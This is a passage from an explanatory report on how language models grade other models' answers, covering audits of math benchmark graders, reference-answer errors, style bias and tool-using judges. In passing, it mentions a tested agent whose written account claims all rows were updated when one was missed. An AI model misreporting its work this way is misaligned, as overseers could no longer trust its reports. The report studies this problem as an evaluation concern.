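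The 96.4% covers only the answers on which the graders disagreed, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The graders agreed on 91.9% of GPT-5's answers, slightly more often than Omni-Judge had agreed with GPT-4o in 2024. But the tested models had changed. The five in the new study score within 11 points of one another, so an error of a few points that affects some models more than others can change their ranking.

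The published scores and the number of disagreements are enough to work out how the two graders' verdicts on GPT-5's answers overlap.

| GPT-5's answers | Omni-Judge accepted | Omni-Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini accepted | 3,343 | 191 |
| GPT-5 mini rejected | 147 | 500 |

GPT-5's two scores are only 44 answers apart because the graders' 191 disagreements in one direction and 147 in the other largely cancel. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts are taken as correct, Omni-Judge accepted 94.6% of GPT-5's right answers and 22.7% of its wrong ones. At the same error rates, the formula for observed scores would give Gemini 87.4% under Omni-Judge, still ahead of GPT-5. Gemini got 83.4%, so Omni-Judge must have graded its answers less accurately than GPT-5's.

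The mathematicians didn't audit Gemini's answers, however, so Gemini's first place depends on GPT-5 mini's grades. That ranking is probably right, because GPT-5 mini put Gemini 128 answers ahead of Kimi and made few mistakes in the audited sample. GPT-5 also dropped from second place to third under GPT-5 mini's grading, so there is no sign that GPT-5 mini grades models from its own family more leniently.

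The larger gap in the audit is that nobody checked the 3,843 answers on which the graders agreed. If both graders were wrong on 1% of them, 38 answers would be mismarked, nearly as many as the 44 that separate GPT-5's two scores. The 500 answers that both graders rejected matter most. Some are GPT-5's mistakes, but in others GPT-5 may have been right and the reference answer wrong. Graders that rely on the reference answer would both reject those, so a search for disagreements can't find them.

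### Recognising an equivalent answer

The mathematicians listed a failure to assess equivalence in 75 of Omni-Judge's 86 errors, a total that includes five cases with dataset faults. Some involved very simple algebra. In a problem about water in a conical flask, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5's was (3 + √93)/6. These are equal because 1/2 is 3/6. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer and wrongly attributed the difference to a mistake in handling the formula for the flask.

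A problem about permutations was much harder to grade. Its reference answer is the sum, for i from 1 to n, of

min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. GPT-5's answer was n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4 the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 also rounds up to 7. Trying a few more values of n would make it likely that the answers are the same, but a proof has to cover every n.

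One way to prove it is to split the sum at the point where the smaller number changes. As long as i is at most (n + 2)/3, the smaller number is 2i − 1. Let k be (n + 2)/3 rounded down. The first k terms are then the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, which add up to k². The other terms count down from n − k to 1, so they add up to (n − k)(n − k + 1)/2. The whole sum is

k² + (n − k)(n − k + 1)/2.

The value of k depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3, which leaves three cases to check.

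| n | k | Reference sum | n(n + 1)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3q | q | 3q² + q | 3q² + q |
| 3q + 1 | q + 1 | 3q² + 3q + 1 | 3q² + 3q + 2/3 |
| 3q + 2 | q + 1 | 3q² + 5q + 2 | 3q² + 5q + 2 |

The last two columns differ only in the middle row, by 1/3, and rounding up removes the difference, so GPT-5's answer is correct for every n. None of these steps is advanced, but a grader that can't do them can only compare the appearance of the two formulas, which look nothing alike.

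GPT-5 mini accepted the answer and Omni-Judge rejected it. The two mathematicians used a group of five models to settle the disagreement. The group included GPT-5, so it was helping to check its own answer, although this proof is short enough for a reader to confirm.

Some equivalence errors come from unstated marking rules rather than weak mathematics. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) compared three graders on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by checking 100 judgments from each by hand. Gemma 2 27B was too lenient, with 15% false positives and no false negatives, while GPT-4o was too harsh, with 10% false negatives and no false positives. All the errors involved units. A more able grader won't settle whether "5" is acceptable when the reference answer is "5 dollars" unless somebody states the rule.

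Programs also make equivalence errors, as PHYBench's grading program did with the rope tension, and they caused most of the grader errors that Ansari and colleagues found.

### When the better answer is marked wrong

For one of the 14 dataset faults, the stronger grader gave the wrong verdict instead. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that there are infinitely many solutions, namely all pairs for which m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). For example, (2, 9) is a solution because 2 × 9 − 1 = 17 and 4 + 81 = 85 = 5 × 17.

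The worked solution stored with the problem shows where the reference answer went wrong. It starts from a solution for which m + n is as small as possible, proves that one of the two numbers must be 1, and then lists only those smallest solutions. GPT-5 also built the larger pairs from them. The sequence that starts with 1 and 2 continues with 5 × 2 − 1 = 9 and 5 × 9 − 2 = 43, and any two neighbours in it form a solution.

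GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to treat the reference answer as correct, so it rejected GPT-5's answer for including pairs that the reference lacked. Omni-Judge accepted the answer because it contained the four reference pairs. It was right only by luck, since by the same reasoning it would also accept an answer that added false pairs to those four. Dataset faults account for 9 of the 12 errors that the mathematicians attributed to GPT-5 mini, so its grading would improve more with better reference answers than with better mathematical ability.

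Ballon and colleagues corrected problem statements but didn't systematically check the reference answers, because the correct answer is not always available for the hardest problems. The original checks were also limited. For problems from contest websites, Gao and colleagues' annotators mainly checked that the answers matched the source. For problems from a public forum, the team kept only those where at least three user-supplied answers agreed. These checks would not catch a mistake in the source or one that several users shared.

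Benchmarks written by experts also contain errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by Epoch AI of FrontierMath, a set of 350 very difficult mathematics problems. The reviewers revised 135 problems and removed 12, so 42% of the problems had errors.

### Does a benchmark saturate when the model outgrows its grader?

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates strong models, usually because they get nearly everything right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated when the three strongest reference models of a half-year period all answer it correctly at the first attempt. Ballon and colleagues argue that scores can also stop rising well below 100% when models become smarter than the grader, because the grader can't detect further improvement.

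Part of this claim holds up. With the error rates estimated from GPT-5's answers, a perfect model would score only 94.6% under Omni-Judge, and a 10-point gain in true accuracy would raise the observed score by about 7 points. The limit is lower for Gemini. GPT-5 mini accepted 3,760 of Gemini's answers, and Omni-Judge accepted 272 fewer. If all 3,760 were right, Omni-Judge recognised at most 92.8% of Gemini's right answers.

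But the study doesn't show that scores become distorted when a model gets better at the test than its grader. The graders didn't take the test, so nobody knows which tested models were better at it than GPT-5 mini. The distortion also didn't grow with the tested models' ability. Claude and DeepSeek, the two least accurate models, lost 4 to 6 points under Omni-Judge, while the stronger GPT-5 and Kimi lost 1 point or nothing. The way a model writes its answers may affect the distortion more than its ability does.

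GPT-5 mini is also a smaller version of GPT-5, but it was at fault in only 3 of the 84 audited cases. A grader with a reference answer can evidently mark a stronger model's answers well if it has enough mathematical ability to compare them with the reference. For this kind of grading, that ability is a better requirement than being smarter than the tested model.

How much ability a grader needs also depends on the task. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that raising the reasoning effort of the models answering exam questions changed their marks by up to 14.3% of full marks. Raising the grader's effort changed the marks it gave by at most 0.6%, because a detailed marking scheme had already settled most decisions. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where graders mark the reasoning of real students, GPT-5.2 gave exactly the same mark as the human graders only 33.9% of the time,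 although it is strong at mathematics.

Scores also stay below 100% without Omni-Judge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) graded Omni-MATH answers with a symbolic algebra program, then by comparing the text, and used a language model only as a last resort. No frontier model scored above 91% unless it could see the worked solution. The models' real mistakes, unanswerable questions, wrong reference answers and grading errors could all contribute to the missing 9%.

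### Reporting the dataset, the model and the judge

Ballon and colleagues propose treating a benchmark as a triplet of dataset, model and judge. Gemini's score on the filtered Omni-MATH-2 would then be reported as 83.4% with Omni-Judge or 89.9% with GPT-5 mini. Readers could see that another company's score from a different grader isn't comparable with either. The researchers also recommend using a grader that is clearly more competent than the tested models or, where none exists, several graders for disputed answers. A clearly more competent grader is hard to find when the tested model is the strongest available.

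Naming the grader lets other people look for its errors, though it doesn't correct them. To do that, they also need the grader's prompt, including any instruction to trust the reference answer, and any limit on how much the grader can read or write. The dataset entry should give the version, because Omni-MATH and the filtered Omni-MATH-2 differ by 247 problems and many edits. The entry for the tested model should also give its settings. In this study GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting, so even a perfect grader wouldn't have compared the two at their best.

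## Whether a grader must be able to solve the question

GPT-5 mini graded GPT-5's olympiad answers well partly because it had reference answers to compare them with. Many tasks have no reference answer, either because nobody has worked one out or because many different responses would be good. The grader then has to judge whether an answer is right without one, and researchers disagree about how well a model can do that for a question it can't answer.

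### Two views of grading

One view is that checking is easier than solving. Anyone can confirm that x = 3 solves x³ − 2x² − 9 = 0 by putting 3 into the equation, without knowing how to solve a cubic. If most questions are like this, a weak model can grade a strong one. The opposing view is that a grader that can't solve a question usually can't check the answer either, so it judges the answer by whether it is well written and plausible.

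The two views lead to different predictions about questions that the grader would get wrong. The table adds a third possibility, in which the grader works out its own answer and compares it with the one being graded.

| How the grader decides | Right answers it accepts | Wrong answers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the answer without solving the question | Most | Few |
| Goes by style and plausibility | Many | Nearly as many |
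| Compares the answer with its own wrong one | Almost none | Those that repeat its mistake |

Some evidence suggests that models can judge what they can't produce. Sieker and Zarrieß, in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, found that many models were much better at judging whether language suits a situation than at producing language that does. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the internal activations of small models that answer reasoning questions poorly still contain useful information about answer quality. The researchers had to extract this information with a separate probe, though, so a small model's written verdict may not reflect it.

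The evidence that style influences graders comes from mathematics. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, showed graders two answers to a problem and asked whether both, one or neither was right. The four best graders were over 95% accurate when both answers were right and did worst when both were wrong. When only one was right, accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the right answer, and was often below 20% when it was the weaker model.

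Simple features of the wording, such as sequences of parts of speech, alone predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts. This doesn't prove that the graders relied on style, because stronger models write differently and also give more right answers. But the graders did badly when the weaker model was right, which shouldn't happen if they were checking the mathematics.

### Grading with the same passage

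A grader may fail simply because it doesn't know a fact that the question requires. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, removed this difference by giving a model a passage that contained the information, having it answer a question, and then having it judge its own answer with the same passage. Two models took four benchmarks this way:

- SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage.
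- DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic.
- HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one place.
- MuSiQue, which requires longer chains of facts.

Answering was more accurate than self-evaluation on three of the four. MuSiQue was the exception.

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then accepts all its answers gives 80 correct verdicts. If it instead rejects 10 right answers and 5 wrong ones, it gives only 75. So if both accuracies are percentages of the same questions, self-evaluation accuracy can fall below answering accuracy only when the model rejects more right answers than wrong ones. On those three benchmarks, the models would therefore have graded more accurately by accepting every answer. The same arithmetic may explain the MuSiQue result, because a model has more wrong answers to reject on a hard benchmark.

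Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input. The models gave the passage three to five times less attention when grading than when answering, and gave very little to the answer they were grading. Attention doesn't reliably show which parts of the input a model uses, but this pattern would be surprising in a grader that carefully checked the answer against the passage. Extra training on answering made the models accept too many answers when grading, and extra training on grading made them worse at answering.

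*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports a similar gap on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Checking an answer is evidently not always easier for a language model than producing one. Bandyopadhyay's experiment is weaker evidence about weak models grading strong ones, because each model judged only its own answers. A model that misread the passage when answering could easily misread it again when grading.

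### Questions that the grader fails

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models grade three other models' answers without access to the correct answers. The 11 graders also answered the questions themselves, so their grading can be compared between questions they could solve and questions they couldn't. The table shows results for four of the graders on a sample of 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro.

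| | Solved: right answers accepted | Solved: wrong answers accepted | Failed: right answers accepted | Failed: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 40% | 74% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 25% | 60% | 49% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 97% | 39% | 85% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 54% | 73% | 59% |

On questions it had solved, Llama accepted right answers 56 points more often than wrong ones. On questions it had failed, the difference was 5 points, so its verdicts were almost no evidence of whether an answer was right. Across all 11 graders, the difference ranged from 36 to 70 points on solved questions and from 5 to 16 on failed ones.

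These results are consistent with the grader judging answers by their style and plausibility. A grader that could check answers without solving the questions would have rejected far more of the wrong answers, and one that compared each answer with its own wrong answer would have accepted almost none of the correct ones. However, the questions the grader failed were also harder, and wrong answers to hard questions may be more convincing to any grader.

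Being able to solve a question isn't enough either. The graders in the table accepted between a quarter and a half of the wrong answers even on questions they had solved. GPT-4 likewise misgraded elementary maths that it could do.

Lin and colleagues summarise the link between answering and grading with a correlation. For each question, let G be 1 if the grader solves it, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the answer it is grading is right. The ordinary correlation between G and J is misleading, because graders do better on right answers, and the questions they can solve are often ones that other models get right too. The researchers therefore remove the linear effect of A:

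r(G, J | A) = (r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)) / √((1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)).

This correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of grader and dataset in their main results, and it never reached 0.5. Their conclusion that grading ability is largely independent of answering ability is too strong. Llama's correlation on MMLU-Pro was only 0.28 despite the fall from 56 points to 5. The correlation can be low because a grader makes many mistakes on questions it solved, even if it is nearly useless on the ones it failed.

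### Grading against a self-written answer

Lin and colleagues then put the grader's own answer into the grading prompt as the reference answer. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations.

One of their examples shows why. Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and uses 5 in a pie, so he has 17 left. A grader that works this out can reject an answer of 11 by comparing two numbers. A grader that leaves out the pie gets 22, and if it relies on that number, it will reject the correct answer of 17 and accept another model's 22. A grader that relies on its own answer grades correctly mostly when that answer is correct, so the higher correlation is largely built into the method and doesn't by itself mean that the grades are more accurate.

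The grader's wrong answers distort scores just as wrong reference answers in a benchmark do. If the grader is 70% accurate and accepts only answers that match its own, a model that answers every question correctly scores 70%, while a weaker model that gives the same answers as the grader, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

Whether the method helps depends on how good the grader is at answering the questions itself. On MMLU-Pro, the method was more accurate than ordinary step-by-step grading only when the grader could answer more than about half the questions. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to vary between datasets. The method is best suited to a strong grader that persuasive wrong answers would otherwise mislead.

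### Small graders with reference answers

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 graders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and concluded that reliable grading doesn't require a large proprietary model. On eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gave the same verdict as a program 89.55% of the time, and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, did so 88.22% of the time.

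The graders received the correct answer with every question, and for the maths problems they also received a worked solution. Like Omni-Judge, they only had to compare answers, not solve the problems. Phi-4 got its best result when it could write only 10 tokens, far too few to work through a competition problem. On the maths benchmarks, 8 of the 13 graders tested both ways did at least as well with these quick verdicts as with long reasoning.

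The best graders scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Laddha and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the common sense that HellaSwag requires. But a grader that has been given the correct option should need little common sense, so some graders may have used their own opinion instead of the reference answer, or failed to find the tested model's final choice.

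*SLMJURY* also had the graders score open-ended conversations from MT-Bench and compared their scores with those of two much larger models. Phi-4 fell from first place to ninth, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. How well a model compares answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will grade when it has no answer to compare with.

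### Tool-use plans without reference answers

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested graders on plans for using software tools. A request might require a model to look up a contract, check when it expires and notify the owner. The tested model saw 8 to 19 tools and had to choose the right ones, fill in their inputs and put the calls in order. Graders gave each plan a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its choice of tools, its inputs, its order and its coverage of the request.

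The researchers compared these marks with those of a program that had the correct plan. They measured agreement as 1 − |p − q|, where p is the program's mark and q is the grader's, averaged over the four marks and all the plans. Six graders, ranging from a 20-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked plans from five models.

The paper reports that all six graders levelled off at 77% to 82% agreement on hard requests without reference answers. Individual results ranged from 69% to 85%, depending mainly on which model had written the plan. Averaged over the five tested models, the best and worst graders were less than two points apart, and using a larger grader brought almost no benefit.

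This is partly because the prompt had graders without a reference start from full marks. A grader of any size that always gave full marks would have an agreement equal to the tested model's average mark. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting mark to 0.5, agreement rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for plans from the two weakest models, but by at most 1 point for the other three. They take this as evidence that the difficulty of the task is what limits agreement on plans from capable models.

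They made requests harder by rewording them to be vaguer while keeping the same correct plan. A vague request can allow several sensible plans, and a grader without the reference can't know which one the program counts as correct. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information, which greater ability would not supply.

Reference answers helped some graders but hurt others. On hard requests, they raised the agreement of QwQ-32B, a medium-sized reasoning model, from about 78% to 83%. Over all requests, they lowered GPT-5.4's agreement by 1.5 points and Gemini's by 3.9. The harm came mostly from easy requests, where Gemini lost about 5.6 points on average, compared with less than 1 on hard ones. Most plans for easy requests were good, so a grader that readily gave full marks already agreed well with the program.

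Verma and colleagues say that these two graders followed the reference too closely and penalised plans that did the same job in a different order. The program also penalises a different order, so the graders probably took off more marks than it did. When the researchers swapped in the reference answer from an unrelated request, Gemini's agreement on medium and hard requests didn't change. They see this as more evidence of over-reliance on the reference. But a grader that relied on an unrelated plan would have failed nearly every plan it graded, so it seems more likely that having any reference at all made Gemini stricter.

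A rubric helped more than any other change to the grading setup. When Qwen3-32B graded Llama 3.3 70B's plans, a rubric with a separate mark for each of the four criteria raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. With another grader and tested model, the rubric raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. Both gains come from runs with reference answers, so they don't show that a rubric can replace a reference answer. Letting QwQ-32B reason before grading changed the results by no more than 0.3 points.

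### Why average agreement can look high

With the notation used earlier, where a is the tested model's accuracy and t and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader accepts, the grader's agreement with the truth is

at + (1 − a)(1 − f).

A grader that accepts every answer has t = 1 and f = 1, so its agreement equals a, the tested model's accuracy. The two tested models in *SLMJURY* solved 95.45% and 82.49% of the GSM8K maths problems, so accepting every answer would have given 89% agreement. The best graders did better than that in mathematics, but an agreement figure near 90% means little without the tested models' accuracy.

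Easy questions also hide a grader's failures on hard ones. The invented benchmark below has 800 questions that the grader can solve and 200 that it can't. The grader accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in the first group, and 75% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones in the second. These rates are close to Llama's on MMLU-Pro.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 800 questions | 760 | 760 |
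| Right answers on the 200 questions | 140 | 60 |
| True score | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Score from the grader | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Grader's agreement with the truth | 86.9% | 83.3% |

The grader marks more than 80% of each model's answers correctly, and its score for A is nearly right. Yet it reduces an 8-point lead to 0.4 points, because the two models differ only on the 200 hard questions, where the grader barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Strong models often differ only on hard questions, because they all answer the easy ones correctly.

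### When a weaker grader is enough

A weaker grader can grade accurately with a correct reference answer if it reliably recognises equivalent answers, which Omni-Judge does not. It can also grade without a reference if the task has a reliable check that it can carry out, such as putting a number back into an equation. Code or search can make such checks possible for more tasks.

It may also be enough for ranking models that are far apart. Stephan and colleagues found that graders consistently picked the model that was better on average, although they often chose the wrong answer to individual questions. The graders' bias towards the stronger model helps with ranking but makes the scores a poor measure of the size of the gap.

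A weaker grader is unsuitable when it has no reference answer and the tested models differ mainly on questions the grader can't solve. Using several weak graders may not help, since they can all accept the same plausible mistake. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a panel of all six graders did no better than the best single grader.

A benchmark builder can test a grader by having it answer a sample of questions with known answers, then measuring t and f separately on the questions it gets wrong. The sample needs many convincing wrong answers to grade, preferably from models as strong as those being tested. If t and f are close together on the questions the grader gets wrong, its marks on them are of little use, even if its overall agreement is high.

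## Graders with search and code, and graders without them

A grader that can't judge an answer from its own knowledge may be able to judge it by using a search engine or running a program. But a grader with tools usually has a different prompt as well, so separating the effect of the tools from the effect of the prompt takes some care. Tools can also make a grader less accurate.

### An agent that chooses its tools

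Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a grader that decides for itself which tools to use. The team, from Cambridge and Apple, calls it the Evaluation Agent. It does pairwise grading in three steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about each of the two answers, such as whether running code might help. Its replies determine which tools the agent uses.
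2. The agent runs those tools on each answer.
3. A language model reads the original request, both answers and the tools' findings, explains its reasoning and picks the better answer.

If no tool seems useful, the agent falls back on an ordinary grader, which reads the two answers and picks the better one. If tools seem useful for only one of the two answers, the agent falls back half the time, at random.

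The agent has three tools. One checks facts by searching the web. Another runs code in OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write and run its own tests for a program. This tool passes only its conclusion to the last step. The third uses the same interpreter with a prompt that restricts it to checking mathematics. The researchers added it because the general code tool had done badly on mathematics in early trials.

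The fact-checking tool follows SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. One of the test pairs is about the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Both answers count the bell chamber as a storey, but one gives the tower eight storeys, which is right, and the other gives it nine. To catch the mistake, the tool has to:

- Split each answer into single facts, so that the number of storeys is separate from everything else in the same sentence.
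- Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone. "The final design included nine stories" has to name the tower, or a search for it would be useless.
- Search the web for each fact, up to three times by default, and have a language model decide whether the results support it.

The original SAFE also discards facts that are irrelevant to the request. Findeis and colleagues left out this step because a false statement counts against an answer even when it is off topic, and the agent can decide in its last step which facts matter most. Checking every fact is slow and expensive. An answer with 20 facts could need 60 searches, so a pair of such answers could need 120.

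### Better tools or a better prompt

To test the fact-checker, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 questions. They put one to three false names, numbers or dates into one answer of each pair and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other. A grader agrees with the ground truth when it picks the answer without the planted errors, so guessing gives about 50% agreement. The table shows the agreement rate for GPT-4o as an ordinary grader with each of two prompts, and for the agent with that grader as its fallback.

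| Prompt of the ordinary grader | Ordinary grader | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: pick the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |

The ArenaHard prompt comes from the benchmark of difficult user requests that Feuer and colleagues studied. It gives much longer instructions than the simple prompt and tells the grader to write its own answer before comparing the two it is grading. Switching from the simple prompt to this one gained 15 points without any search. The agent gained 18 points over the simple prompt but only 2 over the ArenaHard prompt. On this test, 2 points is two pairs of answers, which could easily be chance.

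The agent's two scores are so close because almost all the verdicts behind them are the same. Findeis and colleagues ran the tools and the final decision once for both rows and changed only the fallback, which the agent needed for about 2% of these pairs. So the agent gets about 80% right, and the size of its advantage depends almost entirely on the grader it is compared with. The first row also doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the agent reasons before its verdict and breaks the answers into facts, while the simple grader does neither.

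The researchers separately gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the agent's fixed steps. This did not notably improve its grading on any of the four datasets tested. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o often stopped following the required output format, so a program couldn't read its verdict. In these experiments, search helped only as part of a procedure that set when and how the model used it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may need less guidance.

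Three people without special expertise also graded the 100 pairs. They called a tie 18% of the time. When they picked a winner, they agreed with the ground truth 76.8% of the time, slightly less often than the agent did. A person reading quickly can miss one wrong date in a fluent paragraph, while the agent checks each date separately.

### Code and mathematics

Running code made the largest difference. Findeis and colleagues took 310 competition problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises, and paired each problem's stored correct solution with a failed attempt by GPT-4. The ordinary graders chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They seem to have preferred GPT-4's coding style, which may be self-preference, since they were GPT models too.

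| Test and ordinary grader | Ordinary grader | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| APPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo with the simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| APPS, GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH, GPT-4o with the simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH, GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On the APPS problems, running the programs helped more than a better prompt did. The agent that ran them still chose the wrong program more than a quarter of the time, probably because it had to invent its own tests. A faulty program can pass a few simple tests and fail only on an unusual input.

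The agent's results in mathematics were mixed. It beat both ordinary graders on RewardMATH, which pairs a correct solution to each of 483 problems with a wrong one. The researchers also built a set from the 116 GSM8K school problems that GPT-4o had failed, pairing its wrong answer to each with the correct one. On this set, the agent got only about 56% right, and the ordinary grader with the ArenaHard prompt beat it.

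The second set is unusually hard for a GPT-4o grader because it contains only problems that GPT-4o gets wrong. Many mistakes in school problems come from misreading the situation rather than from bad arithmetic. A grader that misreads a problem will write a program for the wrong calculation, and the program's output will then support the wrong answer.

Two of the 116 reference answers were wrong. In both cases GPT-4o's answer was correct but labeled wrong. The agent consistently chose it, so the test counted two correct verdicts as errors. These cases are less than 2% of the set and don't change the result, but a grader that checks answers independently will sometimes be marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong.

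### Answers that don't need a tool

A grader with tools also has to recognise when not to use them. Findeis and colleagues tested this on the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing graders. The agent fell back on the ordinary grader for 73.9% of these pairs, and its agreement with the ground truth dropped by at most about 2 points with any of the graders.

The researchers read 30 pairs on which the agent had used a tool and chosen wrongly. In 18 of them, the ordinary grader had also been wrong, so the tool had neither helped nor hurt. In nine, some of them among those 18, the agent had used the wrong tool. For example, when the better response refused a dangerous request, the agent sometimes fact-checked both responses and chose the dangerous one because it had more correct facts.

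The agent did more harm on HumanEval, a set of short, simple programming exercises. Ordinary graders based on GPT-4 models already chose the right program over 97% of the time, and using the agent lowered agreement by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code tool adds random errors. A nearly perfect grader makes few mistakes for a tool to correct, so random errors would mostly turn right verdicts into wrong ones.

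### Training a grader to run code

The Evaluation Agent relies on prompts to make a model use its tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the grader to use them. The grader, TIR-Judge, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It reasons in text, writes a short Python program, reads the output and continues until it reaches a verdict. It has no reference answer or search tool.

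One test request asks for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, and found that the second contained some lower-case letters. It chose the first. The ordinary Qwen3-8B counted by reading and got 23 and 20, so it decided that both responses had failed. Its line-by-line counts for the first response add up to 26, not 23. It then chose the second response, partly on the grounds that it had more Os, although its own total for that response was lower.

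The training used about 26,000 sets of answers for which the better answer was known. For each verdict, the model received a reward of

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9V),

where C is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. V is 1 if the output has the required form and any code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0 otherwise. A right verdict with broken code therefore earns only a tenth of the full reward. On requests about safety or general helpfulness, V is also 0 if the model runs any code at all, so the model learns not to use a program to judge, say, a piece of advice.

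The main version, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned without examples from a stronger model. After each round of this training, the researchers kept its successful attempts, preferring short ones with few tool calls. They then trained the original model to imitate those attempts before starting the next round. The table shows how often each grader picked the better of two answers. IFEval and IFBench test whether answers follow instructions, and RewardBench mostly covers general conversation, safety and reasoning.

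| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| MATH | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| IFBench | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% | 93.4% | 90.1% |

Letting Qwen write and run code without extra training raised its scores on IFEval and MATH but lowered them by 8.8 points on IFBench and 5.9 on CodeJudgeBench, where it has to compare programs. The losses are more likely to come from programs that ran but checked the wrong thing, or from Qwen drawing the wrong conclusion from the output, than from broken code. Only about 6% of its code had errors in syntax or format. Gemini, a much stronger model, gained 9 points on IFEval but lost 3.3 on RewardBench.

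TIR-Judge-Zero beat both versions of Qwen on every row, but training would have improved Qwen even without code. The researchers therefore trained another grader on the same data with code switched off. The grader with code was more accurate on reasoning and on following instructions, while the text-only grader was slightly better on chat and safety. The paper's main claim is that TIR-Judge beats other trained graders by up to 6.4% when it scores answers one at a time and up to 7.7% when it compares two, but those graders also differ in their training data and starting models, so this is weaker evidence for the value of code.

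A separate test, RewardBench 2, has the grader pick the best of several answers. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 73.4% on it, close to the 76.5% scored by Claude Opus 4, a far larger model. It beat Claude in mathematics, 84.1% to 74.9%, but scored only 64.8% on questions of fact, where Claude scored 82.7%. A grader can use code to count letters or check a sum, but without search it can't look up a date it never learned.

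### Graders that inspect the result

When a tested model has to change something, such as a spreadsheet or a database, a written account of what it did may not be enough to grade it. The account might list every row as updated when the model missed the last one. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested graders that can inspect the spreadsheet or database directly.

AJ-Bench has 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks, and the grader has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The attempts fall into three groups:

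| Kind of task | Tasks | Attempts | What the grader can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 61 | 183 | The live web |
| Files and databases | 42 | 229 | The files or database after the attempt |
| Office programs | 52 | 104 | The computer and document after the attempt |

For the second and third groups, the researchers replay the tested model's actions in a fresh copy of the environment, so the grader starts in the state the tested model left behind. The grader can open a file, query the database or look at the screen, and it has 60 tools across the whole benchmark.

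One search question asks for the release date of the latest version of a technical report, as of December 2025. The answer to be graded is 9 August 2025. A grader without tools couldn't confirm the date. A grader with a browser opened the report's page, found 19 September 2025 and rejected the answer. The first grader couldn't have worked out the date by reasoning longer, because it lacked the current information that the browser provided.

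The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

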